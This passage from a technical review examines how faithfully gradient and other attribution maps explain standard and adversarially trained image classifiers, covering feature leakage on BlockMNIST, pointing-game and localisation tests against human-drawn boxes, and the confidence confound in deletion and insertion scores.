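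For networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and infinite width, earlier work shows that if gradient descent converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, one that makes the smallest value of $y f(x)$ over the data as large as possible for weights of a given size. Theorem 1 states that there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient, for every input, has the same non-zero length in each of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero in the others. The gradient thus separates blocks that can hold the signal from blocks that never do, but it does not show which block holds the signal in a particular input.

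The classifier in the proof has only two kinds of hidden unit, and its output depends on the input only through the sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d/2} u^*\cdot x_i.$$

Using the same units for every position gives a larger margin, for weights of the same size, than using a separate detector for each position. But it also makes the gradient point in the same direction for every input. The theorem guarantees that such a classifier exists, but not that training always produces it, and it does not cover deeper networks.

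An experiment by Shah and colleagues agreed with the theorem. They set $d = 10$, used single numbers as blocks and removed the noise, so each input had ten coordinates, all 0 except one of the first five, which was +1 or −1. They trained a linear classifier, a standard network with 10,000 hidden units, and a network of the same size that was adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.35. All three classified every test input correctly. The gradients of the linear classifier and the standard network gave the first five coordinates equal weight, although the standard network was flexible enough to weight them differently for each input. The robust network's gradient highlighted the coordinate that held the signal.

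They have no proof for adversarial training, only a conjecture about the max-margin solution when ε is close to 0.5. In the conjectured network, each hidden unit depends on a single coordinate and outputs zero until that coordinate exceeds 1/3 in absolute value. This network's gradient is non-zero only at the signal. But with five signal positions, an attack larger than 0.4 makes the network's score negative, whereas a network with a threshold of 0.45 would withstand an attack of 0.45. The conjecture therefore cannot be right as stated for ε near 0.5, though a threshold that rises with ε would give the same kind of gradient. In their experiments, trained networks did develop units of roughly this type. Most biases were negative, and the most influential units were aligned to single coordinates.

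### Sensitivity and use

An invented example with five coordinates shows what the two kinds of network do. One coordinate is +1 or −1, the rest are 0, and the sign of the non-zero coordinate is the label. Let one classifier compute the plain sum,

$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^5 x_i,$$

which is the classifier from the proof, up to a constant factor, for sums between −1 and 1. The other classifier soft-thresholds each coordinate before adding. It replaces any value between −0.35 and 0.35 with 0 and moves larger values towards 0 by 0.35:

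$$G(x) = \sum_{i=1}^5 \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max(|x_i| - 0.35,\, 0).$$

Both classifiers label every input correctly. For the input $(0, 1, 0, 0, 0)$, the worst ℓ∞ attack of size 0.35 lowers every coordinate, giving $(-0.35, 0.65, -0.35, -0.35, -0.35)$.

| | Plain sum $F$ | Thresholded sum $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.65 |
| Gradient | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Score after the attack | −0.75 | 0.30 |
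| Gradient × input | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |

The attack on $F$ succeeds because it gains 0.35 from each of five coordinates, four of which are empty. $G$ ignores small values in the empty coordinates, so the attack can only weaken the signal. Adversarial training has to remove the sensitivity to empty coordinates to make the score robust, and this also makes the gradient clean. This mechanism differs from the sparsity that an ℓ1 penalty produces in a linear classifier, because a linear classifier has to treat all five coordinates the same way in every input.

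Both gradients are exact derivatives, so both maps are accurate for very small changes. The cluttered map is better at predicting the effects of larger ones. Raising the first coordinate by 0.5 raises $F$ by 0.5, as its gradient predicts, but raises $G$ by 0.15 when its gradient predicts no change. Setting the second coordinate to 0 lowers $F$ by 1, as predicted, but lowers $G$ by 0.65 instead of the predicted 1. The standard classifier therefore has the more faithful map under the agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues, which judges scores by how well they predict the effects of interventions. Their validity condition weakens the first comparison, since no training input has a second coordinate at half strength.

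So leakage is a failure only if the map is read as showing what contributed to the current output. The gradient of $F$ at an empty coordinate correctly predicts that the output would respond if something appeared there, even though the coordinate contributed nothing to the current output. Shah and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the marks in the null block reflect counterfactual changes, and they call the phenomenon natural in hindsight. They still consider it misleading, because people normally use attribution maps to find the regions of the given image that mattered, and would conclude from the marks that the block was important. Their objection is reasonable, but it concerns what users infer from the gradient and does not show that the gradient describes the function incorrectly.

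If that is the problem, changing the map can also fix it, without adversarial training. Gradient × input estimates the effect of setting a coordinate to zero, and in the example it gives $(0, 1, 0, 0, 0)$ for both classifiers, which removes the leak. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives the same result for $F$, whose gradient is constant.

### Leaks that remain

On BlockMNIST, Shah and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes. On standard networks, all five methods marked the null block as well as the digit.

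Part of the reason is that the null block in BlockMNIST contains a square. Multiplying by the input removes a leak only where the pixels are zero, and the strokes of the square are nonzero. But this does not explain why occlusion marks the square. Occlusion measures how the output changes when part of the image is covered, so the standard network's output must change when parts of the square are covered, even though blanking the whole square leaves the predicted label the same.

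A second invented example reconciles the two results. Each block has two pixels. The digit of the positive class is $(1, 0)$, that of the negative class is $(0, 1)$, and the null pattern is $(1, 1)$. The classifier subtracts the second pixel from the first in each block and adds the two differences. An image with the positive digit on top and the null pattern below is $(1, 0 \mid 1, 1)$, which scores $1 + 0 = 1$. Gradient × input gives $(1, 0 \mid 1, -1)$, which correctly marks both null pixels, since removing the first lowers the score to 0 and removing the second raises it to 2. Removing both leaves the score at 1, because their contributions cancel.

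If standard networks handle the square in this way, maps that highlight it are faithful at the level of pixels, and the assumption that the null block is unimportant holds only for the block as a whole. Checking this on BlockMNIST would require adding up the signed scores within the null block, which nobody seems to have done. The occlusion evidence is also weak because it comes from pictures of maps, which do not show how much the output changed.

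On robust networks, the same methods marked only the digit, except for layer-wise relevance propagation on the ResNet-18. Occlusion does not use gradients, so the absence of the square from its maps suggests that the robust networks depend less on the square and that their gradient maps correctly omit it. The experiment with a planted letter "A" in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* supports this, since the adversarially trained network responded relatively little to noise on the letter.

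The separation is less clear in a later study, *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024). It measures the leak as the Euclidean norm of the Integrated Gradients scores for the pixels in the null block, averaged over images. A perfect map of a network that ignores the block would score 0.

| Training | Leakage | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack |
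|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, one-step FGSM | 3.324 | 0.00% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 3.461 | 21.14% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 2.313 | 28.05% |
| Penalty proposed by Yang and colleagues | 2.259 | 29.36% |

PGD training reduced the leak by only about 37%. The gradient penalty, of the kind Ross and Doshi-Velez used against adversarial attacks, made the network considerably more robust but hardly changed the leak. Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness is not enough to suppress leakage. They think the gradient penalty had little effect because it keeps the gradient of only one class's score small, so the network can still respond to patterns tied to other classes. Their own penalty applies to the gradient of a quantity that combines the scores of all classes.

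Leakage has two weaknesses as a measure for comparing networks. It counts contributions that cancel, so the two null pixels in the second example would give a leakage of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ although their sum is 0. It also grows with the scale of the network's output. Halving all of a network's scores would halve its attributions and its leakage, even though the same share of the map would fall on the null block. Robust networks tend to have smaller gradients, so part of the 37% may reflect scale. Dividing leakage by the length of the whole map would show whether it does.

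### Other planted features

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, planted features in two datasets. Their Hard MNIST puts a digit at a random place on a coloured background, with smaller digits and patches of noise as distractions. The other dataset consists of chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia", with a small, barely perceptible patch of noise added at a random position in every normal image. When they moved the patches to the pneumonia images, the trained network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. This shows that the network follows the patch even when the rest of the X-ray indicates the other label, which makes it stronger evidence of what the network uses than accuracy alone.

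They scored each map by its overlap with the planted feature. For a feature of $n$ pixels, they took the map's $n$ highest-ranked pixels and divided the number that were also in the feature by the number in either set. The plain gradient of an ordinary network scored 0.117 on Hard MNIST and only 0.017 on the X-rays. SmoothGrad scored 0.252 and 0.045. The X-ray result is consistent with feature leakage, since a network that responds to a patch in any position will have gradients in every position.

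Distractor Erasure Tuning trains networks for a different kind of robustness than the adversarial kind. It alternates between searching for the smallest mask that lets a uniform colour replace everything outside it without changing the output much, and adjusting the network so that this replacement has even less effect, while keeping its predictions close to those of the original network. The resulting masks had an overlap of 0.461 on Hard MNIST and 0.821 on the X-rays. The adjusted networks agreed with the originals on at least 99.5% of unmodified images in all three datasets tested, including one of celebrity photographs.

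These figures support the idea that a network's training affects how well it can be explained. They do not show that the gradient improves, because both the network and the way of computing the map changed. Bhalla and colleagues also point out that adversarial robustness requires a network to be insensitive to small changes everywhere, while their method requires it to be insensitive only to the removal of uninformative regions.

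The X-ray test could also be unfair to adversarially trained networks. An attacker with a reasonable perturbation budget could erase a barely perceptible patch, or add one to a pneumonia image, so a robust network would probably learn to ignore the patch and use the lungs instead. A map that marked the lungs would then be correct but score close to zero. A planted feature allows a fair comparison only if both standard and robust networks can use it, as with the large, high-contrast digits of BlockMNIST.

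The same group trained standard networks to concentrate their gradients in the top left corner of every image while keeping their accuracy. On Hard MNIST, the plain gradient's overlap fell from 0.117 to 0.002 and Grad-CAM's from 0.295 to 0.040. The networks still had to use the digit to classify the images, so here too a gradient map, though an exact derivative, poorly indicated which pixels the prediction depended on.

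Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, compared maps with known directions in image space instead of known informative pixels. They trained a generative model on handwritten digits and used its decoder to produce new 1,024-pixel images from lists of ten numbers. The decoder let them compute, at any image, all the directions that lead to other images it can produce. They measured what fraction of a map's length lies along these directions. For a random map, this fraction is about $\sqrt{10/1024} \approx 0.1$. Adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks raised the fraction for gradients on this dataset and on the others they tried, though for most of the others they had to estimate the directions.

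In this experiment, a property of the images is known exactly, but the pixels the classifier uses are not. Bordt and colleagues observe that the part of any map along these directions looks structured, even if the map is random, and need not explain the decision. The experiment therefore confirms that robust gradients are closer to natural images, but it supports their faithfulness only to the extent that one accepts this closeness as a sign of faithfulness.

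### From synthetic images to photographs

Leakage occurs on BlockMNIST, but it is less certain that leakage explains the negative DiffROAR scores of standard ResNets on photographs. In the ten-coordinate problem, we can calculate the effect of leakage alone. The standard gradient gives equal scores to the five coordinates that can hold the signal and zero to the other five. If we keep only the top-ranked coordinate and break ties at random, the signal survives in a fifth of the inputs, and a new network can reach $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 60\%$ accuracy. The bottom-ranked coordinate never holds the signal, so keeping it gives 50%. The difference is +10 points, which is still positive but smaller than the +50 for the robust network's gradient.

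Leakage thus lowers the score in this problem but leaves it positive, because the gradient still ranks every possible signal position above the positions that never matter. The negative scores on photographs must have an additional cause, which may be a dependence on many weak features, since a few such features are of little use to a new network.

The informative pixels in photographs are also not known in advance. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the ground truth for real images ill-defined, because an explanation depends on the model, which may have learned unanticipated shortcuts. Its synthetic alternative places circles, squares and triangles on busy cartoon backgrounds drawn from the same distribution for every class, so that only the shape can reveal the label. Photographs rarely meet this condition, because objects tend to appear in typical surroundings.

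In some tasks, every region of the image is informative. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* gives the example of a dataset that mixes ordinary photographs with pictures of deep space, where the background helps to identify the class. An informative pattern, such as a texture, may also share its pixels with uninformative patterns. In such cases, a test of whether the map covers the right pixels has no correct answer.

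On BlockMNIST, the robust networks could ignore the decoy square without losing any accuracy, because digits are large and easy to tell apart. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, robust networks do lose accuracy, which suggests that they give up features that predict the label. The BlockMNIST result supports the claim that a robust network's gradient map is clean because the network has stopped responding to an irrelevant decoy. On photographs, the blank areas of such a map may also cover useful features that the standard network still uses and its map correctly marks.

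## The pointing game and other tests against human-drawn boxes

Datasets such as ImageNet come with boxes that people drew around the objects. Because nobody knows in advance which pixels of an ordinary photograph are informative, several tests treat the box as the right answer and check whether a map's highest scores fall inside it. These tests need no retraining, so they take little enough compute to run on a dozen networks and nine attribution methods at once.

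### Pointing and localisation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game to compare attribution methods. The tester names an object that is in the image, such as "chair", computes the map for that class and takes the single highest-scoring pixel. If the pixel lies on an annotated chair, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. The score for a category is

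$$\text{Acc} = \frac{\#\text{hits}}{\#\text{hits} + \#\text{misses}},$$

and the overall score is the mean over categories. The map does not have to cover the whole object. The classifier's accuracy does not enter either, because the tester supplies the label.

Zhang and colleagues widened every annotated region by a tolerance margin of 15 pixels. One of the methods they tested, class activation mapping (CAM), adds up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each multiplied by its output weight for the class. CAM's maps are only 7 pixels along the shorter side, so the peak of an enlarged map can miss a small object just because the resolution is low. The researchers also slightly blurred the gradient maps, which were noisy at the level of single pixels, and this improved the scores a little.

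Weakly supervised localisation uses more than one pixel of the map. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which the tester rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, keeps the pixels above a threshold, and draws the tightest box around the largest connected patch. The box counts as correct if the area of its intersection with the human-drawn box is at least half the area of their union. A 100 × 100 box that is the right size but 30 pixels too far to the left passes, because $7{,}000/13{,}000 = 0.54$, while one that is 40 pixels too far to the left fails, because $6{,}000/14{,}000 = 0.43$.

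Choe and colleagues use the best-performing threshold for each method, because a fixed threshold favors methods whose score distributions happen to suit it. The same precaution makes sense when comparing robust and standard networks, because robust networks have sparser maps.

Both tests assume that the classifier recognises the image by the object in the box.

### Centre bias

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a test against boxes needs a baseline that ignores the classifier. Zhang and colleagues used one that always points at the centre of the image. On PASCAL VOC 2007, it scored 69.5%, while the gradient of a VGG-16 network scored 76.0%. On harder images, with small objects and at least one other category present, the scores were 42.6% and 56.8%. Layer-wise relevance propagation did slightly worse than the centre baseline on one of the networks.

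For localisation, the baseline is a round blob of scores in the middle of the image. In *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022), a pixel at distance $r$ from the centre of the image gets the score

$$C(r) = e^{-r^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

Any threshold turns the blob into a disc, and the tightest box around a disc is a centred square. The width σ hardly matters, because a suitable threshold gives a square of any size. Choe and colleagues found that this baseline, which draws the same square on every image, matched the human box on 52.5% of ImageNet images, while CAM averaged 63.5% over three architectures.

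Large objects make the problem worse. If an object's box fills 60% of the image, a box around the entire image overlaps it by 0.6 and counts as correct, though it gives no information about where the object is.

### Twelve networks and nine methods

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, ran the largest comparison of robust and standard networks on these scores. They used five architectures (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2), each in a standard version and a robust version trained on PGD images. They also included two ResNet-50 networks trained with AdvProp, which mixes clean and adversarial images. One used a single attack step per adversarial image and the other used five.

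The nine attribution methods fall into three groups:

- Gradient-based: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, and SHAP, which estimates a pixel's effect averaged over all combinations of the other pixels being present or absent.
- CAM-based: CAM and Grad-CAM. CAM needs a particular final layer, which AlexNet and MobileNet-v2 lack.
- Perturbation-based: RISE, Extremal Perturbation, Meaningful Perturbation (which searches for the smallest blur that destroys the class score) and LIME (which hides random sets of image segments and scores each segment by the outputs in which it stayed visible).

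Nourelahi and colleagues started from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and removed those with more than one box. They also removed those whose box covers more than half the image, citing the centre baseline. They drew 2,000 of the remaining images at random. For each architecture they also drew 2,000 images that both the standard and the robust network classify correctly. They tuned the settings of the perturbation methods separately for each network on 250 other images. Besides the two localisation scores, they computed Deletion and Insertion, which track the network's confidence and have separate problems.

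### Gains for gradient maps only

On the correctly classified images, robust networks scored significantly higher than standard ones with the gradient-based methods (p < 0.003). Nourelahi and colleagues found no significant difference for CAM-based or perturbation-based methods. The table shows the percentages averaged over the five architectures, or over three for CAM.

| Method | Pointing game, standard | Pointing game, robust | Localisation, standard | Localisation, robust |
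|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 72.5 | 84.2 | 42.2 | 51.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 79.2 | 85.3 | 44.1 | 45.8 |
| SHAP | 78.6 | 85.2 | 39.3 | 45.9 |
| CAM | 90.9 | 89.4 | 66.7 | 68.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 85.2 | 85.5 | 62.1 | 62.5 |
| RISE | 91.8 | 91.1 | 50.9 | 62.6 |
| LIME | 79.5 | 76.5 | 45.9 | 45.1 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 72.8 | 67.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 90.8 | 88.6 | 60.6 | 57.5 |

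The results differ widely between architectures, which the averages don't show. In the pointing game, the plain gradient improved most on the architectures where it scored lowest for the standard model. From standard to robust models, its accuracy rose from 64.5% to 86.2% on ResNet-50 and from 66.2% to 86.0% on DenseNet-161, but only from 76.5% to 79.9% on AlexNet. For Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the robust AlexNet localised about 7 points worse than the standard one.

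Despite the finding of "no significant difference", the robust network has the lower pointing score in 19 of the 20 pairs with the four perturbation methods. Most of the gaps are small, and the significance test compares two unpaired groups that mix methods whose scores differ by 20 points. A test that paired each robust network with its standard counterpart would probably detect a small disadvantage for the robust networks.

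RISE is the exception in the other direction, with a higher localisation score on the robust network for all five architectures, by about 12 points on average. The tuning may explain this, because RISE builds its masks from a coarse grid, and the tuned grid had 6 or 7 cells per side for the standard networks but only 3 or 4 for the robust ones. Larger cells produce larger blobs, which fit a box around an object better.

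The scores also depend on which images are used. On the 2,000 random images, which include misclassified ones, RISE scored 87.2% in the pointing game on standard networks and 77.2% on robust ones. Robust networks misclassify more photographs (the robust ResNet-50 has 56% accuracy and the standard one 76%), and a map has little to highlight for a class that the network did not recognise. The plain gradient still scored higher on robust networks (78.7%) than on standard ones (69.4%) on these images.

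The AdvProp networks mostly scored between the standard and purely adversarially trained networks. For the plain gradient on ResNet-50, the pointing scores were 64.5% after standard training, 73.2% and 75.6% for the two AdvProp networks, and 86.2% after purely adversarial training. Averaged over methods, the five-step AdvProp network scored below the standard one, at 78.5% against 80.1%, but only because its Grad-CAM score was oddly low, at 58.8% compared with 91.1% for CAM. The two methods should give the same map up to a constant on ResNet-50. It averages each final feature map and applies one linear layer, so the gradient of the class score with respect to a feature map is the output weight divided by the number of positions. Replacing the Grad-CAM score with the CAM score would raise the average to 82.6%, again between the standard and purely adversarial averages.

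The AdvProp results also fit poorly with the idea that gradients improve as robustness increases. Nourelahi and colleagues measured 69% and 74% accuracy for the AdvProp networks and 36% for the robust ResNet-50 under a seven-step ℓ2 attack with a budget of 3. If these surprisingly high figures are right, the networks that best withstand the attack do not have the gradients that do best in the pointing game.

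### Noise or resolution

The methods may disagree because both kinds of network respond to the same regions and adversarial training only removes noise from the gradient. Results from RISE, which uses no gradients and measures how the output changes when parts of the image are hidden, support this explanation. Its highest-scoring pixel falls on the object about as often for standard networks as for robust ones. If the standard networks had depended on the background much more often, their highest-scoring pixels should have fallen there more often too.

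Noise greatly lowers scores in the pointing game because the test uses only a single pixel. Suppose an image has 50,000 pixels, of which 5,000 belong to the object, and the map's scores are random noise with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.5 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Object pixels score higher on average, but the background has nine times as many chances to produce an extreme value, so the highest pixel lands on the object slightly less than half the time. If we average the same map over blocks of 25 pixels, the standard deviation of the noise falls to 0.2 and the highest block lies on the object almost every time, even though the network and its evidence haven't changed.

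The localisation score has a similar weakness. Thresholding a noisy map leaves scattered specks, and the largest connected one can be tiny. Rescaling a map that has one extreme pixel also compresses the values of all the other pixels. According to Lunk and colleagues, ℓ∞ training shrinks weak gradient entries. Such shrinking should raise both scores even if the network still uses the same part of the picture.

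In Wang and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, a larger share of the plain gradient's attribution lay inside the box for the robust ResNet-50 than for the standard one. However, the overlap between the box and the positively scored pixels stayed at 0.33, and the share of pixels in the box with a positive score stayed at 0.50, as expected if the signs were random. The large gradient values moved towards the object but the signs remained uninformative, so scores based only on the sign show no benefit from robust training.

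Alternatively, the coarse methods may lack the resolution to show a difference. A 7×7 CAM map of a 224-pixel-wide image has cells 32 pixels wide. If one network recognises a dog by its fur and another by its outline, their maps could highlight the same few cells, and both would count as hits for a box around the dog. Equal scores would then rule out only large differences, such as one network using the dog and the other the lawn.

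Coarse maps also score hits more easily. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which tests attribution methods on a vision transformer, reports that KernelSHAP has the highest pointing-game score, 0.961, because its maps are constant over whole image segments. Only one pixel of the highest-rated segment has to lie on the object for a hit.

The two readings are compatible, since networks can agree on the region and differ within it. The box scores support the first reading at the scale of whole objects. But they don't show whether the scattered peaks of a standard gradient are errors in the map or correctly show sensitivity to faint patterns. A correct map can look scattered, since even a linear classifier's exact gradient can look like static. A gradient-free test that hides very small patches could help separate these cases on both kinds of network.

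### When the classifier does not use the object

Choe and colleagues show how an exact map can fail. They divide an image of a duck into patches, such as head, feet, sky and water, and score each by the true probability that the image shows a duck given that patch. Suppose the scores are 0.95 for the head, 0.7 for the water and 0.4 for the feet, since ducks often hide their feet when they swim. No threshold selects the whole duck without the water, because any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Choe and colleagues prove that this happens whenever some background patch predicts the class better than some part of the object. They propose changing the data, for example by adding pictures of water without ducks.

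The lemma is about finding objects, but it applies equally to explanations, as with the classifier that identifies boats by the water.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the map for "sink" sometimes peaked on the faucet, and the map for "ski" sometimes peaked on the ski poles. They list these as failures and explain them by the fact that the objects often appear together. But if the classifier does identify sinks by their faucets, the map is a correct explanation that the pointing game counts as a miss. Elsewhere in the paper, they conclude from a map for "father" that concentrates on the child that the classifier has learned to associate fathers with children.

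A high box score is therefore evidence of plausibility. It supports faithfulness only if there is separate evidence that the classifier uses the object. This condition causes more trouble when comparing two networks than when comparing two methods on one network. Suppose a standard network recognises 20% of the photographs by their background and a robust network only 5%, and both have perfectly faithful maps. Their pointing scores would be 80% and 95%. The 15-point gap would come entirely from what the networks use, but it would look like a difference in map quality.

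RISE provides some of the missing evidence because it hides parts of the image and measures the effect. For the correctly classified images of Nourelahi and colleagues, the region with the largest effect lies on the object more than 90% of the time on average, for both kinds of network. So the assumption behind the boxes seems roughly true for these images. The peak of the standard ResNet-50's gradient misses the object in about 35% of them, and most of those peaks probably miss the region with the largest effect too. This is the best argument the box tests offer for the faithfulness of robust gradients, but it applies to large changes to the image and much less to small ones, for which the gradient is exact in either network.

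Two gaps weaken the argument. Nourelahi and colleagues report no centre baseline for their filtered images, so some of RISE's hits may come from broad blobs in the middle of photographs with centred objects. The averages also do not show whether the gradient and RISE point to the same place in the same image. Comparing their peaks image by image would test the gradient against the network's own behaviour without a human-drawn box.

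Tuning for box scores can also make maps worse in other respects. *Playing the network backward* proposes an attribution method with adjustable settings and reports each setting's maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the map when the image is slightly disturbed. This was 0.729 for the setting chosen for its localisation and about 0.17 for the two most stable settings. The paper describes this as trading robustness and faithfulness for localisation.

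### Newer networks

Nourelahi and colleagues studied convolutional networks, not transformers. Recent work applies box tests to vision transformers, but not to adversarially trained ones. *DAVE* (2026) scores maps on the ImageNet boxes for conventional transformers and for B-cos models, whose layers are designed to make their computation easier to attribute to the input. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains two transformers to give consistent attributions when the image is flipped. The "robust" in its title refers to recognition under geometric changes such as flips, not under adversarial attacks.

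In that study's transformers, as in the convolutional networks, the effect of training on box scores depended on the attribution method. Localisation improved most for the search-based method that the training itself used, and the results for a gradient-based method were mixed. The training also nearly doubled the stability of the maps on the smaller transformer, from 0.14 to 0.27.

Studies of adversarial training still use convolutional networks. Bhusal and colleagues measured the maps' sparsity, stability and scores on a pixel-removal test, and collected ratings from 65 people, but did not measure agreement with boxes. The evidence that adversarially trained networks localise better therefore comes from convolutional architectures from 2012 to 2018, and whether this advantage carries over to vision transformers remains open. Transformers begin by dividing the image into patches, so the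 noise in their gradients may have a different structure, and adversarial training may have more or less of it to remove.

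## Deleting, inserting and nudging pixels without retraining

Deletion and Insertion change an image's pixels in the order that an attribution map ranks them, run the original network on each changed image, and record the network's confidence in the class. Unlike tests against human-drawn boxes, they don't assume that the classifier uses the object, and unlike tests with retraining, they don't replace the classifier with a new one. They need no annotation and little computation, so researchers often use them to rank attribution methods on one network. Comparing two networks this way is riskier, because the scores depend on each network's confidence as well as its map, and robust networks are usually less confident.

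### How the two scores work

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the deletion and insertion scores alongside the RISE attribution method, because tests against human-drawn boxes penalise a correct map when the classifier uses the background.

Deletion starts from the original image and removes the highest-ranked pixels a few at a time. If the map has found the pixels that matter, the probability of the class falls quickly. Insertion starts from an empty canvas and adds the highest-ranked pixels, so a good map makes the probability rise quickly. Let $x^{-s}$ be the image after $s$ steps of removal, $x^{+s}$ the canvas after $s$ steps of adding, and $p_c$ the probability of class $c$. Over $S$ steps, the scores are

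$$\text{Deletion} = \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_c(x^{-s}), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_c(x^{+s}).$$

Each score is approximately the area under a curve of probability plotted against the fraction of pixels changed. Both lie between 0 and 1, and a good map has a low Deletion score and a high Insertion score. Some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023).

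A removed pixel still needs some value, and the choice affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues found that adding pixels to a plain canvas can create false evidence. If the added region is oval, for instance, the network may classify it as a balloon. They therefore start Insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges. For Deletion they use a constant grey instead, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

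Deletion and Insertion also test the network on different kinds of image. Deletion's images stay close to the original at first, while Insertion's begin far from it (*Making Sense of Dependence*, 2022). The first few steps largely determine each score (*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, 2021), so sharp maps tend to do better on Deletion and spread-out maps on Insertion. In the 2021 paper's Insertion results for 2,000 ImageNet images, gradient × input scored below a random map on three of four networks, while the smooth maps of RISE scored two to four times as high as the random map. Robust training makes gradient maps sparser or smoother, depending on the attack, so it could change both scores just by changing the map's shape.

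### Opposite verdicts on robust networks

Nourelahi and colleagues compared standard and robust ImageNet networks by computing deletion and insertion scores for the same maps they had tested against bounding boxes. They removed or added 448 pixels per step and set empty pixels to zero, which is mid-grey after the usual scaling, in both tests. They compared a standard and a robust network for 43 combinations of architecture and attribution method, since they used nine methods on five architectures but CAM cannot handle two of the architectures.

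In all 43 pairs, the robust network had the better Deletion score and the standard network had the better Insertion score. This was true whether the method used gradients, feature maps or perturbations, whereas in the box tests the type of method made a difference.

Results this uniform suggest that the scores measure something other than the maps. In one example, the CAM maps of a standard and a robust GoogLeNet for a picture of a pay phone look nearly the same, yet the robust network's map scores better on Deletion and the standard network's map scores better on Insertion. In another, Meaningful Perturbation gives poor maps of a drumstick for both ResNet-50 networks, yet the robust one still has the better Deletion score, 0.01 against 0.03.

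The Insertion and Deletion scores are positively correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across all images, networks and methods. A good map should have a high Insertion score and a low Deletion score, so a map that does well on one usually does badly on the other.

Neither score is closely related to which part of the image the map highlights. On correctly classified images, their correlations with the pointing game and with localisation lie between −0.10 and 0.18. On randomly chosen ImageNet images, the correlation between Insertion and the pointing game reaches 0.38. Misclassified images may explain the increase, because they tend to have both a low probability for the true class and a map that misses the object.

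### The confidence confound

Nourelahi and colleagues suspected that Deletion scores depend on confidence, the probability that a network gives to the class. They estimated that standard networks are about 1.8 times as confident as robust ones, with ratios from 1.4 for DenseNet-161 to 2.1 for MobileNet-v2. Confidence and Deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88 across network averages and a correlation of 0.78 across single images.

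The averages for correctly classified images show an even closer match. Sorting the ten standard and robust networks by confidence gives almost the same order as sorting them by Deletion score, except that the robust versions of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 change places. (The robust AlexNet and MobileNet-v2 tie on confidence.)

An invented example shows how this can happen without any difference between the maps. Suppose that two networks lose confidence at the same relative rate as pixels disappear. After removal of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels, each has 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0 times its starting confidence. By the trapezoid rule, the area under this relative curve is

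$$0.25 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.1 + \tfrac{0}{2}\right) \approx 0.34.$$

Suppose the starting confidences are 0.89 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the robust one, the averages that Nourelahi and colleagues measured. If both networks have the same relative curve, with an area of 0.34 under it, their Deletion scores are $0.89 \times 0.34 \approx 0.30$ and $0.56 \times 0.34 \approx 0.19$. Lower is better for Deletion, so the robust network scores better. If the relative curve for Insertion is the same one run backwards, the Insertion scores are also 0.30 and 0.19. Higher is better for Insertion, so the robust network scores worse. In this example, the difference in starting confidence alone produces both of the reported results.

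Stopping early makes the problem worse. If the test deletes only 25% of the pixels, relative confidence averages 0.75 and the Deletion scores are 0.67 and 0.42, even closer to the starting confidences.

The two AdvProp networks were about as confident as the standard ResNet-50 (0.90 and 0.91, compared with 0.89) but withstood the study's attack far better than any other network. If robustness itself lowered the Deletion score, they should have scored lower than the standard network. Instead, they averaged 0.121 and 0.112, slightly worse than the standard network's 0.108 and about twice the robust network's 0.057.

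Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either score to compare networks whose confidence differs. The problem also occurs outside image classification and adversarial training. In *Robust Infidelity* (2023), a study of text classifiers, language models with the same architecture and similar accuracy get very different scores when a test masks their input word by word. Different random starting weights are enough to cause this, because they change the models' outputs on masked text.

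### Correcting for confidence

The simplest correction is to divide each score by the starting confidence, which gives 0.34 for both networks in the invented example. The table shows Nourelahi and colleagues' plain-gradient scores corrected in the same way. Each cell lists the standard network's score first and the robust network's second.

| Architecture | Confidence | Deletion | Deletion ÷ confidence | Insertion | Insertion ÷ confidence |
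|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.79 / 0.41 | 0.061 / 0.033 | 0.077 / 0.080 | 0.522 / 0.347 | 0.66 / 0.85 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.78 / 0.49 | 0.089 / 0.064 | 0.114 / 0.131 | 0.536 / 0.431 | 0.69 / 0.88 |
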